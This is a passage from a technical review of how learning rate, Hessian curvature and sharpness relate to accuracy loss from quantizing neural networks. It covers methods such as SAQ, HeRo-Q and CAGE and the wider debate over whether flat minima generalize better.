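His follow-up experiment suggests that the learning rate alone doesn't explain the 4-bit gap. He restarted training from step 70,000 and continued the same cosine schedule for 30,000 steps, but with about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million. The gap ended at 12.3%, compared with 47.0% in the original run. This could be an effect of data, since the restarted model saw about 0.25 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, or of curvature, since smaller batches tend to keep λmax down. The comparison is also confounded because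 the restarted model's full-precision perplexity worsened to 44.0.

In another version, Armstrong raised the learning rate back to its peak every 10,000 steps, and the gap ended at 16.7%. The final measurement came at the end of a cycle, just after the rate had decayed again, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that higher rates help.

### Training data or learning rate?

Before these studies, researchers had mostly attributed the damage from rounding to the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding harmed models more when they had been trained on more data, at every model size tested. They suspected that the weights of such models hold more information, so disturbing them does more harm. Past a certain point, extra training data would make the quantized model worse.

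Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 quantized Pythia checkpoints, from models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters without the embeddings, and P the number of bits. Doubling the training data increases the damage by 44%, and doubling the parameters reduces it by about 15%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9, close to the 4.6 expected from the squared rounding error alone. Going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies it by 9.3, much more than the expected 5.4. For models trained on 100 trillion tokens, the formula predicts severe damage at 2 and 3 bits.

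Pythia's learning rate falls as the number of tokens grows, so these checkpoints can't separate their effects. To separate them, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on different amounts of data, using two learning-rate schedules. With cosine decay, the damage from rounding grew with data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one.

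The last part of Armstrong's Pythia run also fits the formula badly. From step 100,000 to step 143,000, the number of tokens increased by 43%, so the formula predicts that the rise in loss at 4 bits should grow by 21%. It grew 4.7-fold, while the learning rate fell from 29% of its peak to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the formula to GPTQ results and stopped at step 98,000, after which the training data repeats, so it needn't hold exactly beyond that point. Still, the amount of data is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

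Long training does seem to have some effect of its own. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of the Pythia run, the number of tokens tripled but the learning rate hardly changed, and the damage at 4 bits grew by about a third. Watts and colleagues also tested 60-million-parameter models on a constant-then-decay schedule. Those trained on the most data, 192 billion tokens or 3,200 per parameter, were the most sensitive to 4-bit rounding. The 160-million-parameter model in which data made no difference was trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter. Perhaps the amount of data matters mainly when it is very large for the size of the model.

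Ouyang and colleagues explain their result by how much the weights change during training. Early on, weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the network has to work well across a range of values. Later they barely change, and rounding pushes them outside the range covered in training. But the size of these changes depends on the learning rate, so this explanation fits a learning-rate effect at least as well as a data effect.

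### Predicting the loss from the landscape

*Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* rounded 18 models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters, to 36 number formats in which blocks of weights share a scale. It then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's loss after GPTQ.

The forest had eight inputs. Three described the number format: the number of bits, the number of exponent bits and the block size. The others were the model's parameter count, its original loss, the relative size of the error from plain rounding, the loss after plain rounding, and the slope of the loss at the rounded weights. The predictions were reasonably accurate for MPT-7B and Pythia-1B, two models from families that weren't in the forest's training data.

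The loss after plain rounding carried the most weight. No input was a second derivative, so the forest's success isn't evidence for λmax or the trace. Nor is it much of a prediction from the full-precision model, because the most useful input already comes from rounding that model to the same format. (The importance scores indicate which inputs the forest relied on, not what causes the damage.)

The same study measured the loss along random directions from the original weights. The loss stayed low at first, then rose faster than a parabola, and finally levelled off. The flat start and steep rise resemble the basin and walls that Li, Ma and Cui describe. Quadratic approximations typically failed once the error exceeded about 10% of the length of the weight vector. The 4-bit error in Li, Liu and colleagues' Llama model was 16% of the length of its weight vector.

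Rounding errors pointed in flatter directions than random errors did, and GPTQ's errors pointed in even flatter ones. In OPT-1.3B, GPTQ greatly reduced the loss at 3 bits but made little difference at 6, 4 or 2 bits. At 3 bits, the error was large enough to reach the steep part of the loss in the direction of plain rounding, but not in the direction of GPTQ's error. The original model's λmax is the same at every precision, so it couldn't have been used to predict at which precision GPTQ would help.

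### How far the evidence goes towards a cause

The learning rate has a causal effect on quantization error, at least in small language models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while keeping the architecture, dataset and quantizer the same, and both the error and the curvature changed. The evidence for the large open models is only correlational, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measurements.

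Establishing that the learning rate acts through curvature is harder, because the learning rate also changes other things, including the gradient. With AdamW, the gradient grows near the end of training, which might make the first-order term of the Taylor expansion matter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with AdamC, a modified optimizer that reduces the growth. The quantization error was almost identical, so the growing gradient is probably not the cause.

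The learning rate at the end of training doesn't determine the error either. In one comparison, a model trained with a cosine schedule had a lower error than models trained with a constant-then-decay schedule, even though its learning rate was lower than theirs during the decay. Its peak learning rate was much higher, which may have left it in a flatter region of the loss.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can also lower the error. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its five latest checkpoints. At full precision, the averaged model did worse than models whose learning rate had decayed, but at 3 bits it did better than all of them. Their analysis suggests that averaging leads to wider minima, which agrees with the curvature explanation, but averaging also changes the weights in other ways.

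Even the curvature along the exact direction of a weight change can be a poor guide to the change's effect on loss. Watts and colleagues tested this for fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a new task. They compared the quadratic term for the actual weight change with the actual rise in the original loss. The quadratic term usually overestimated the rise, and by more in models that had trained on more data. The test didn't include rounding, but it shows that two models' quadratic terms can differ by much more than their actual rises in loss.

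A stronger test of curvature would change it while leaving the learning-rate schedule alone, and then measure the loss after rounding.

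## Whether lowering the top eigenvalue is what improves a quantized network

Higher learning rates and weight averaging lower curvature only as a side effect. Other methods are designed to lower it, most of them during QAT, and several papers report both a smaller λmax and higher accuracy. High curvature causing the accuracy loss would explain this result, but so would a method improving accuracy in some other way while also flattening the loss surface.

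### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss everywhere within a distance ρ of its weights. Near a minimum, the highest loss within that distance is about ½λmaxρ² above the loss at the minimum. If two minima have the same loss, the one with the smaller λmax therefore has the lower worst-case loss.

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too much computation, so SAM moves the weights a distance ρ straight uphill, along the gradient g:

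ε = ρ g/‖g‖

It computes the gradient at w + ε and applies it to the original weights, w. For example, at the point (0.1, 0.1) on the trough 100x² + y², the gradient is (20, 0.2). With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move leads to about (0.15, 0.1005), where the gradient is (30, 0.201). The update is 50% larger than usual in the steep direction and almost unchanged in the shallow one. In a real network, where curvature varies from place to place, this larger update tends to move training out of steep regions.

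### Perturbing quantized weights

A network in QAT has both latent and quantized weights, so SAM could perturb either. Liu and colleagues compared three options while developing their method, Sharpness-Aware Quantization (SAQ).

Case 1 computes the perturbation from the gradient of the latent weights and adds it to the quantized weights. Clipped weights have no latent gradient, so a latent weight of 1.2 that clipping reduces to 0.875 gets no perturbation, even if the loss changes very steeply with that weight. Liu and colleagues call this a mismatch.

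Case 2 perturbs the latent weights and then rounds them, which can erase the perturbation. With a step size of 0.125, moving a latent weight from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect, because both values round to 0.25. But if the latent weights are evenly spread, a perturbation of 0.01 pushes 8% of them over a rounding threshold, and each of those moves by a full step. The average change across all weights is still 0.01, but it comes entirely from that 8%.

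Case 3 rounds first, computes the gradient at the quantized weights, and perturbs those weights off the grid. This avoids both problems, and Liu and colleagues chose it for SAQ. Case 3 flattens the smooth loss around the quantized weights.

### Accuracy and λmax side by side

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each option. At full precision, its accuracy was 76.8%.

| Training | Accuracy, W4A4 | λmax, W4A4 | Accuracy, W2A2 | λmax, W2A2 |
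|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 71.8 | 73.9% | 60.1 |
| Case 2 | 77.0% | 14.0 | 74.2% | 24.4 |
| Case 1 | 77.3% | 6.6 | 74.3% | 12.6 |
| Case 3 (SAQ) | 77.6% | 6.3 | 74.5% | 9.5 |

At both precisions, accuracy is higher where the eigenvalue is lower, as the curvature explanation predicts, but the sizes of the gains fit less well. At 4 bits, λmax fell by 80% between ordinary training and case 2, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points. Between case 1 and case 3, λmax fell by only about 5%, but accuracy rose by another 0.3 points. At 2 bits, a 48% fall came with a gain of 0.1 points and a 25% fall with a gain of 0.2. Liu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

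λmax fell most in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. With 4-bit weights and activations, its λmax was 14,564 after ordinary training and 676 after SAQ, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.2%. This 95% fall in λmax came with a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for a 91% fall in ResNet-50. Even after SAQ, the transformer's λmax was nine times that of the ordinarily trained 4-bit ResNet-50, but the transformer was 2.7 points more accurate. The raw value of λmax is therefore little use for comparing architectures.

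SAQ generally helped less at 2 bits than at 4. Liu and colleagues speculate that the loss gets sharper at lower precision, which would make it harder to smooth. They support this with plots of the loss along random directions, but their eigenvalues are mixed. After ordinary training, λmax was lower at 2 bits than at 4, while in all three SAM variants it was higher. However, they list ρ for ResNet-50 as 0.65 at 2 bits and 0.95 at 4 bits, so the 2-bit networks may have stayed sharper because SAM perturbed them less.

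Liu and colleagues computed the eigenvalues by power iteration on 10,000 training images. They don't specify whether they differentiated at the latent or the quantized weights, or how they handled rounded activations. These choices could affect the comparison between rows, since clipping by itself can lower the straight-through eigenvalue.

### What else SAQ changes

SAQ's full objective adds the ordinary quantized loss to the perturbed one. In ResNet-18, the perturbed loss alone raised accuracy from 67.3% to 67.5% at 2 bits and from 71.1% to 71.3% at 4 bits. Using both losses raised it to 67.8% and 71.6%. More than half of the gain at each bit width came from adding the ordinary loss, which does not penalize sharpness.

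Adding the two gradients also doubles the step where they agree, and Liu and colleagues don't mention halving the learning rate to compensate. A higher effective learning rate can lower λmax by itself. But doubling the rate would only halve the stability limit, so the larger step is unlikely to explain the whole 11-fold fall in ResNet-50.

SAQ's gain also exceeds the accuracy lost to quantization. The ordinary 4-bit ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points less accurate than the full-precision network, while SAQ gained 1.1 points. SAM was originally a method for training full-precision networks, and it may improve quantized networks in a similar way. In ViT-B/16, SAQ ended with a slightly higher training loss than ordinary training but a much lower validation loss. The λmax bound can't explain that pattern, because it limits how much rounding raises the loss on the data used to compute the Hessian,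 which here was training data.

Liu and colleagues also tried flattening the network before quantizing it. They trained a full-precision ResNet-18 with SAM, then ran ordinary QAT from those weights. Accuracy was 67.4% at 2 bits and 71.1% at 4 bits, almost the same as without SAM. They suggest that the quantized weights end up too far from the full-precision ones for the flat start to help much. The 90 epochs of ordinary QAT may instead have removed the flatness. They report no eigenvalues for these networks, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

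The most useful experiment would have been a sweep over ρ with λmax measured at each value. Liu and colleagues ran the sweep on a 4-bit ResNet-18, and accuracy rose and then fell as ρ increased. They attribute the fall to harder optimization. Without the λmax measurements, it isn't clear whether the most accurate network was also the flattest.

Yang and colleagues came closer to targeting λmax directly with HERO, whose error bound appeared earlier. HERO penalizes the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Squaring gives large eigenvalues most of the weight. In a trough with eigenvalues of 200 and 2, the top one contributes 40,000 of the 40,004 total. HERO estimates Hz by moving the weights slightly along z and measuring the change in the gradient. To save computation, it uses only the gradient's direction for z instead of averaging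 over many vectors. The penalty therefore acts on the eigenvalues whose eigenvectors have a component along the gradient, and it can reduce several of them at once.

### Flatter networks from other objectives

*MEC-Quant* rewards a network for producing features that spread over many directions, on the theory that low-bit networks use too few. Its objective has no curvature term, but its W2A2 network had a much lower top eigenvalue than LSQ's, 155.73 against 520.24. The "mean eigenvalue", which the paper doesn't define, was also lower by a factor of 3.3. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the top eigenvalue from that of the others, and a difference in weight scale could produce the same pattern.

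The paper also doesn't identify the network or dataset behind these eigenvalues, so they can't be matched to a particular accuracy gain. It reports gains of 0.6 to 11.5 points over LSQ in 16 W2A2 comparisons, covering four networks, two datasets and two versions of the method. The largest gain came from the version that learns from a full-precision teacher, which also changes the training loss.

A related method, Feature-Perturbed Quantization (FPQ), adds uniform noise of up to half a quantization step in either direction to the inputs of convolutional layers during QAT. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* introduces FPQ and justifies it with the trace formula, which implies that training with random noise should favour a small Hessian trace. But the derivation assumes that the noise is added to the weights. FPQ adds it to the features, which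 penalizes curvature with respect to the features, and this need not match curvature with respect to the weights.

In practice, the trace with respect to the weights did fall, and it was well below LSQ's throughout training for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. The paper discusses the top eigenvalue but plots only the trace, so it provides no direct evidence about the eigenvalue.

FPQ also includes distillation, which trains the quantized network to match the features of the full-precision one. In a ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W2A4), the two parts had these effects:

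| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| LSQ | 88.36% |
| Noise only | 89.30% |
| Distillation only | 89.66% |
| Both | 89.92% |

Distillation alone brought 1.30 of the 1.56 points, and adding noise brought the other 0.26. Accuracy was highest when each layer received noise 10% of the time. With noise in every layer at every step, accuracy was 89.48%, lower than with distillation alone. The paper doesn't give the trace for distillation and noise separately, or for each amount of noise.

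On CIFAR-100, FPQ was less accurate than LSQ for both MobileNets at W4A4 and W2A4. It did better than LSQ for both at W2A2.

### Reshaping the Hessian before rounding

Zhang and colleagues lower an eigenvalue without training the network to be flatter. Their post-training method, HeRo-Q, multiplies each layer's weights by an invertible matrix, rounds the result, and then undoes the multiplication. If the weights are w = Tw̃ and rounding w̃ produces an error δ̃, the error in the original weights is Tδ̃. The quadratic term becomes

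½ δ̃ᵀ(TᵀHT)δ̃

The matrix TᵀHT is the "effective" Hessian, and HeRo-Q tries to reduce its top eigenvalue. The original Hessian, H, doesn't change. (HeRo-Q approximates H for each layer from the layer's inputs, as GPTQ does, rather than from the model's loss.)

T combines smoothing and rotation. Smoothing stretches weights with high curvature before rounding, which makes the effective loss less steep in those directions. Rotation mixes the weights together.

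Smoothing can lower the top eigenvalue without reducing the loss caused by rounding. For the loss 100x² + y², stretching x by √200 and y by √2 gives an effective Hessian with both eigenvalues equal to 1, down from 200 and 2. Suppose both weights range from −1 to 1 and share one grid. After stretching, the grid has to cover a range 14 times as wide. In the original units, the rounding error in x is the same as before, but the error in y is 10 times as large. The expected rise in loss therefore roughly doubles, even though the top eigenvalue is 200 times smaller.

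If x ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, the same stretch makes the error in x 10 times smaller and leaves the error in y unchanged, so the expected rise in loss falls by a factor of about 50. The effective eigenvalues are identical in the two examples, but the stretch changes the rounding error differently in each.

Rotation offers a cleaner test, because it can't change the eigenvalues at all. Zhang and colleagues tested each operation separately, using GPTQ to do the rounding, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

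| Method | Lowers effective λmax? | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | – | 11.41 | 6.41 |
| GPTQ | No | 13.30 | 6.75 |
| Smoothing only | Yes | 12.75 | 6.72 |
| Rotation only | No | 12.61 | 6.69 |
| Both (HeRo-Q) | Yes | 11.94 | 6.43 |

Rotation alone helped slightly more than smoothing alone in both models. Adding smoothing to rotation still lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.69 to 6.43. But stronger smoothing eventually raised perplexity while continuing to lower the effective λmax. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to weights that no longer fit the quantization grid well.

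Zhang and colleagues also measured the rounding error against the original Hessian, for Llama-3.1-8B with 3-bit weights. Compared with GPTQ, HeRo-Q reduced the length of the error by 19% and the quadratic term, δᵀHδ, by 71%. The rest of the reduction in δᵀHδ came from the error's direction. They calculated an alignment score, which is δᵀHδ as a fraction of its maximum for an error of that length. The score fell from 0.36 with GPTQ to 0.13 with HeRo-Q, and perplexity fell from 20.13 to 8.02.

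The alignment scores are surprisingly high. For independent errors, the score would be the average eigenvalue divided by the largest, which is tiny for the long-tailed spectra that Zhang and colleagues describe. GPTQ should score lower still. The way they combined the scores across layers may explain the high values. If the relative changes are right, though, most of the benefit came from the size and direction of the error, while the original λmax stayed the same.

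### Improvements without a lower λmax

Other methods improve quantized networks without lowering λmax. AdaRound and GPTQ do not change the original network's Hessian. Li, Liu and colleagues used WinQ to improve 1- and 2-bit language models while deliberately raising the largest absolute eigenvalue.

Curvature-Aware Gradient Estimation, the method that Tabesh, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, developed for QAT, is meant to use curvature instead of reducing it. Like WinQ's resets, but in smaller and more frequent steps, it pulls the latent weights towards their quantized values:

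w ← w − ηc(w − Q(w))

Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the pull. With η = 0.02 and c = 5, each step moves a latent weight a tenth of the way to its quantized value. Training settles where the pull balances the gradient of the loss, so any small move that lowers the loss also takes the weights further from the grid. Tabesh and colleagues apply the pull only in the last 5–20% of training, because earlier the weights cross so many thresholds that the pulls largely cancel out.

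CAGE has two versions. The coupled version adds the correction to the gradient before Adam processes it, so that Adam's usual rescaling, a rough stand-in for curvature, applies to the correction too. The decoupled version applies the correction after Adam's step, without any curvature scaling. An appendix to the preprint, *CAGE* (2025), compares them on Llama-style models trained from scratch at W4A4. The baseline is QuEST, an existing QAT method:

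| Method | 30M parameters | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuEST | 26.475 | 23.062 | 19.123 |
| CAGE, coupled | 26.271 | 22.752 | 18.948 |
| CAGE, decoupled | 26.277 | 22.747 | 18.944 |
| 16-bit training | 24.715 | 21.491 | 17.923 |

The two versions have almost identical perplexity, so the curvature scaling made almost no difference. Tabesh and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the direction of the correction. They used the decoupled version for most of their experiments, so despite its name, the method mostly works without curvature information. In their largest model, with 800 million parameters, the method lowered perplexity from 12.482 to 12.182, closing 38% of the gap to 16-bit training.

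In the 50-million-parameter model, the distance between the latent and quantized weights kept growing under QuEST but fell sharply once CAGE's correction began. As with WinQ's resets, the benefit may come from fewer weights flipping between grid values. Tabesh and colleagues report no eigenvalues, so λmax could have risen or fallen.

Tabesh and colleagues also compared CAGE with LOTION, a 2025 method that does penalize curvature. LOTION's training objective includes the expected rise in loss from random rounding, which amounts to a weighted Hessian trace. In a 100-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights, the two methods had similar losses early on, but CAGE ended with a clearly lower loss. The comparison is tentative because no official code for LOTION was available, so they had to write their own version.

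## Whether a sharper minimum is a worse one

Much of the research on sharp minima is about whether a sharp minimum gives a network worse accuracy on new data before its weights are rounded. Whether a sharp network loses more accuracy when it is rounded is a separate question, and the answers can differ. In the experiments of Watts and colleagues, for instance, the models that lost the least accuracy to rounding were not the ones that were most accurate beforehand.

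Whether a sharper minimum generalizes worse is easily confused with whether it loses more accuracy when quantized, probably because both can be pictured as a shift between the weights and the minimum. New data gives a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If its minimum is slightly shifted, the trained weights have extra loss on the new data, which grows with the curvature as the loss from rounding does. However, rounding moves the weights by a measurable amount, while the test surface need not be a shifted copy of the training surface.

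### One function, many sharpnesses

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the Hessian can change enormously while the network's outputs stay the same. A simple example is a network that multiplies two weights and should output 1, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum with zero loss. The Hessian there has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. So λmax is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network outputs 1 at both.

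Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the Hessian without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α gives identical outputs for every input. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, such rescaling can push the largest eigenvalue above any chosen number, unless the Hessian is zero to begin with. Another measure of flatness, the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, is infinite at every minimum they consider, so by that measure all of them are equally flat.

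Test accuracy can't differ between rescaled copies, because they compute the same function. The loss from rounding can, depending on the grid:

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| λmax | 2 | 100 |
| Rise in loss if each weight grows by 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| λmax bound for that error | 0.02 | 50 |
| Rise in loss if each weight grows by 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.129 |

If the step size scales with each weight, equal relative errors have the same effect at both points. In this case λmax rises fiftyfold with no change in accuracy or in quantization loss. The bound does even worse than λmax. It rises 2,500-fold, because the error vector is longer at (10, 0.1) as well. (At (1, 1) the true rise is slightly above the bound because this loss is not exactly quadratic.)

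The argument fails when both weights share a fixed grid. An error of 0.05 barely changes a weight of 10 but changes a weight of 0.1 by half, so the loss rises about 25 times as much as at (1, 1). With a fixed number of bits, the loss rises even more because the grid must cover values up to 10, which makes its steps ten times as wide.

Real quantizers fall between these two cases. If each layer has a single step size, rescaling whole layers changes nothing. But multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 increases the step size for all the other units in the layer. Floating-point formats are closer to the first case, because their allowed values are more widely spaced for large weights.

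### Adjusting for the size of the weights

A common repair multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the magnitudes of the two weights it refers to:

diag(|w|) H diag(|w|)

At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), each row of this adjusted Hessian is (1, 1), so its top eigenvalue is 2 at both points. If r lists the relative error in each weight, the quadratic term for rounding is ½rᵀ times the adjusted Hessian times r. The adjusted Hessian therefore gives the right curvature when errors are proportional to each weight, but not when the weights share a fixed grid, where it would not show the 25-fold difference in the table.

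It is less clear how much the rescaling argument matters in practice, because it shows only that very sharp copies exist, not that training finds them. With a learning rate of 0.05, for example, the 2/η limit is 40, so gradient descent could not settle at (10, 0.1). *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to discard curvature altogether, but it doesn't justify using λmax to compare two finished networks, because gradient descent doesn't use the size of the gradient to predict which network will be more accurate.

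Some researchers have looked for information in the Hessian that rescaling does not change. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) rescaled a two-layer ReLU network and found that this changed the spectrum but not the relationship between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between classes.

Even the adjusted Hessian depends on the network's confidence, which can change without affecting accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Doubling w from 5 to 10 leaves every answer unchanged, but the loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045, the ordinary curvature falls by almost the same factor, and the adjusted curvature falls from 0.166 to 0.0045. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for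 networks trained with cross-entropy. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs can keep lowering both its loss and its sharpness.

### From a link to a general doubt

The modern interest in sharpness goes back to Keskar and colleagues, who reported in 2016 that networks trained with large batches reached sharper minima and did worse on new data. Counterexamples soon followed. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured λmax in DenseNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Larger batches gave a larger λmax, as Keskar and colleagues had reported. But regularized networks also tended to have a larger λmax than unregularized ones, and the regularized networks did better on new data.

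Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether λmax explains generalization by changing the training method. Large learning rates and SAM improved generalization in training with small random batches, but not in full-batch gradient descent. Batch normalization improved generalization even though it did not reliably lower λmax. Kaur and colleagues concluded that λmax can explain generalization only to a limited extent.

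Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran a much broader test with adaptive sharpness, which looks for the highest loss in a region around the weights that extends further for larger weights. It is a magnitude-adjusted measure, so the rescaling argument doesn't apply to it. They compared it with test error in several collections of models:

- **56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.
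- **72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.** Sharpness did not identify the best models on ImageNet. On sketches and other unusual images, flatter models were consistently worse.
- **50 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seed.** Rank correlations with test error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of data augmentation, flatter networks did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, which helps accuracy in some settings and hurts it in others.

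Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple regression model that suggests why no single measure of sharpness works everywhere. Each coefficient in the model is a product of two weights, such as w₁w₂. With a suitable adjustment for magnitude, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better sign if they all matter about equally. Whether average or worst-case sharpness predicts test error therefore depends on the data.

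Smaller studies of λmax since then have had mixed results. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) trained two image classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Choosing the saved checkpoint with the lowest λmax gave 55.4% accuracy for one network and 56.4% for the other, compared with 56.9% and 56.8% for a criterion based on the shape of the spectrum. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) found that an upper bound on λmax was associated with test performance in small smooth networks. About 90% of its roughly 350 solutions had a low bound, so the association depends on about 35 outliers.

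### What lies beyond the minimum

If the Hessian describes only the immediate surroundings of a solution, measures of the wider loss landscape might provide additional information. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) tested this by training thousands of networks, varying network size, batch size, and the amount and quality of the data. They measured λmax and the Hessian's trace, and also compared networks trained separately in the same way, using two measures.

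The first comparison, mode connectivity, searches for a curved, low-loss path between the weights of two trained networks. If even the best path crosses a region of higher loss, the loss landscape is poorly connected. The second comparison measures how similar the two networks' outputs are.

In their main experiment, with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, two groups of networks had almost equal Hessian eigenvalues, but the group with ridges between its solutions had lower test accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the landscape was well connected, separately trained networks gave similar outputs, and the solutions were locally flat, so flatness alone couldn't identify the best networks. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues suspect that researchers had earlier found a link between flatness and accuracy because they had mostly studied good models trained on good data.

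These comparisons are inconvenient because they require training the same network at least twice. They also don't directly show the effect of rounding, because a low-loss path between two solutions may bend in any direction, whereas rounding moves the weights to one particular point.

### Sharper and more accurate

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) proposes that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. The paper starts with a standard test function for optimizers, (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)². Its four minima are equally good solutions, since all have a value of exactly zero, but their top Hessian eigenvalues range from 80.6 to 133.8.

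Next they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, moving the circles closer together with each experiment. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. Separating closer circles required a tighter boundary between the classes, which came with a sharper minimum.

For real images, they trained each network in several ways from ten random seeds. Within a seed, every version started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They avoided λmax because of the rescaling argument and used measures that rescaling layers doesn't affect. Two of these were the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines gradients with weights, and relative flatness, which combines the curvature and weights of the last layer. Despite its name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum. These are the averages for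 ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy worked out from the published gap between training and test:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

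Augmenting the training images with random rotations and crops raised accuracy by 16.6 points and increased sharpness by a factor of roughly 100. The flattest network was the least accurate. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima, also increased both accuracy and sharpness.

Some of that increase may come from a difference in confidence. The plain networks had reached a training loss of about 0.0001, where cross-entropy has very little curvature, while the augmented networks still misclassified 1% of the training images. In the one-weight classifier above, a similar difference in loss changed the adjusted curvature 37-fold. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not compare these networks at equal training loss, so the table doesn't prove that a more intricate function caused the sharpness. It does show that the flatter of two networks can be much worse.

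Greater sharpness does not always improve accuracy. As SAM's distance ρ increased, test accuracy rose to 83.5% at 0.25 and then fell to 62.9% at 0.5, while the Fisher–Rao norm kept rising, from 8.7 to 14.8. At the smallest ρ, the network was both flatter and more accurate than the baseline network. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher–Rao norm, whereas augmentation multiplied the norm by 54 and raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

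They also warn that a trend within one group of networks can reverse when groups are pooled (Simpson's paradox). Andriushchenko and colleagues saw much the same thing in their ResNets. Sharpness comparisons are safest between networks that differ in only one respect.

### Noise in the data can set the sharpness

Noise in the training labels can also make two networks differ in sharpness, even if they learn the same function. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proved this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row without activation functions. Such a network has infinitely many minima, for the same reason that w₁w₂ = 1 has infinitely many solutions.

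Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches, does not treat these minima equally. When labels are noisy, individual examples still have gradients at a minimum, although the gradients average to zero. At small learning rates, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

Stochastic gradient descent drifts along the set of minima to wherever the batch gradients are smallest. This is also the flattest minimum if every output has the same amount of noise, but not otherwise.

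In a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs, the formulas give a λmax of 2 where SGD settles if both outputs are equally noisy. If the noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, λmax is 8.5, and at a hundred times it is 72. The two weight matrices divide the scale between them differently in each case, but their product is the same, so the predictions on new data are identical.

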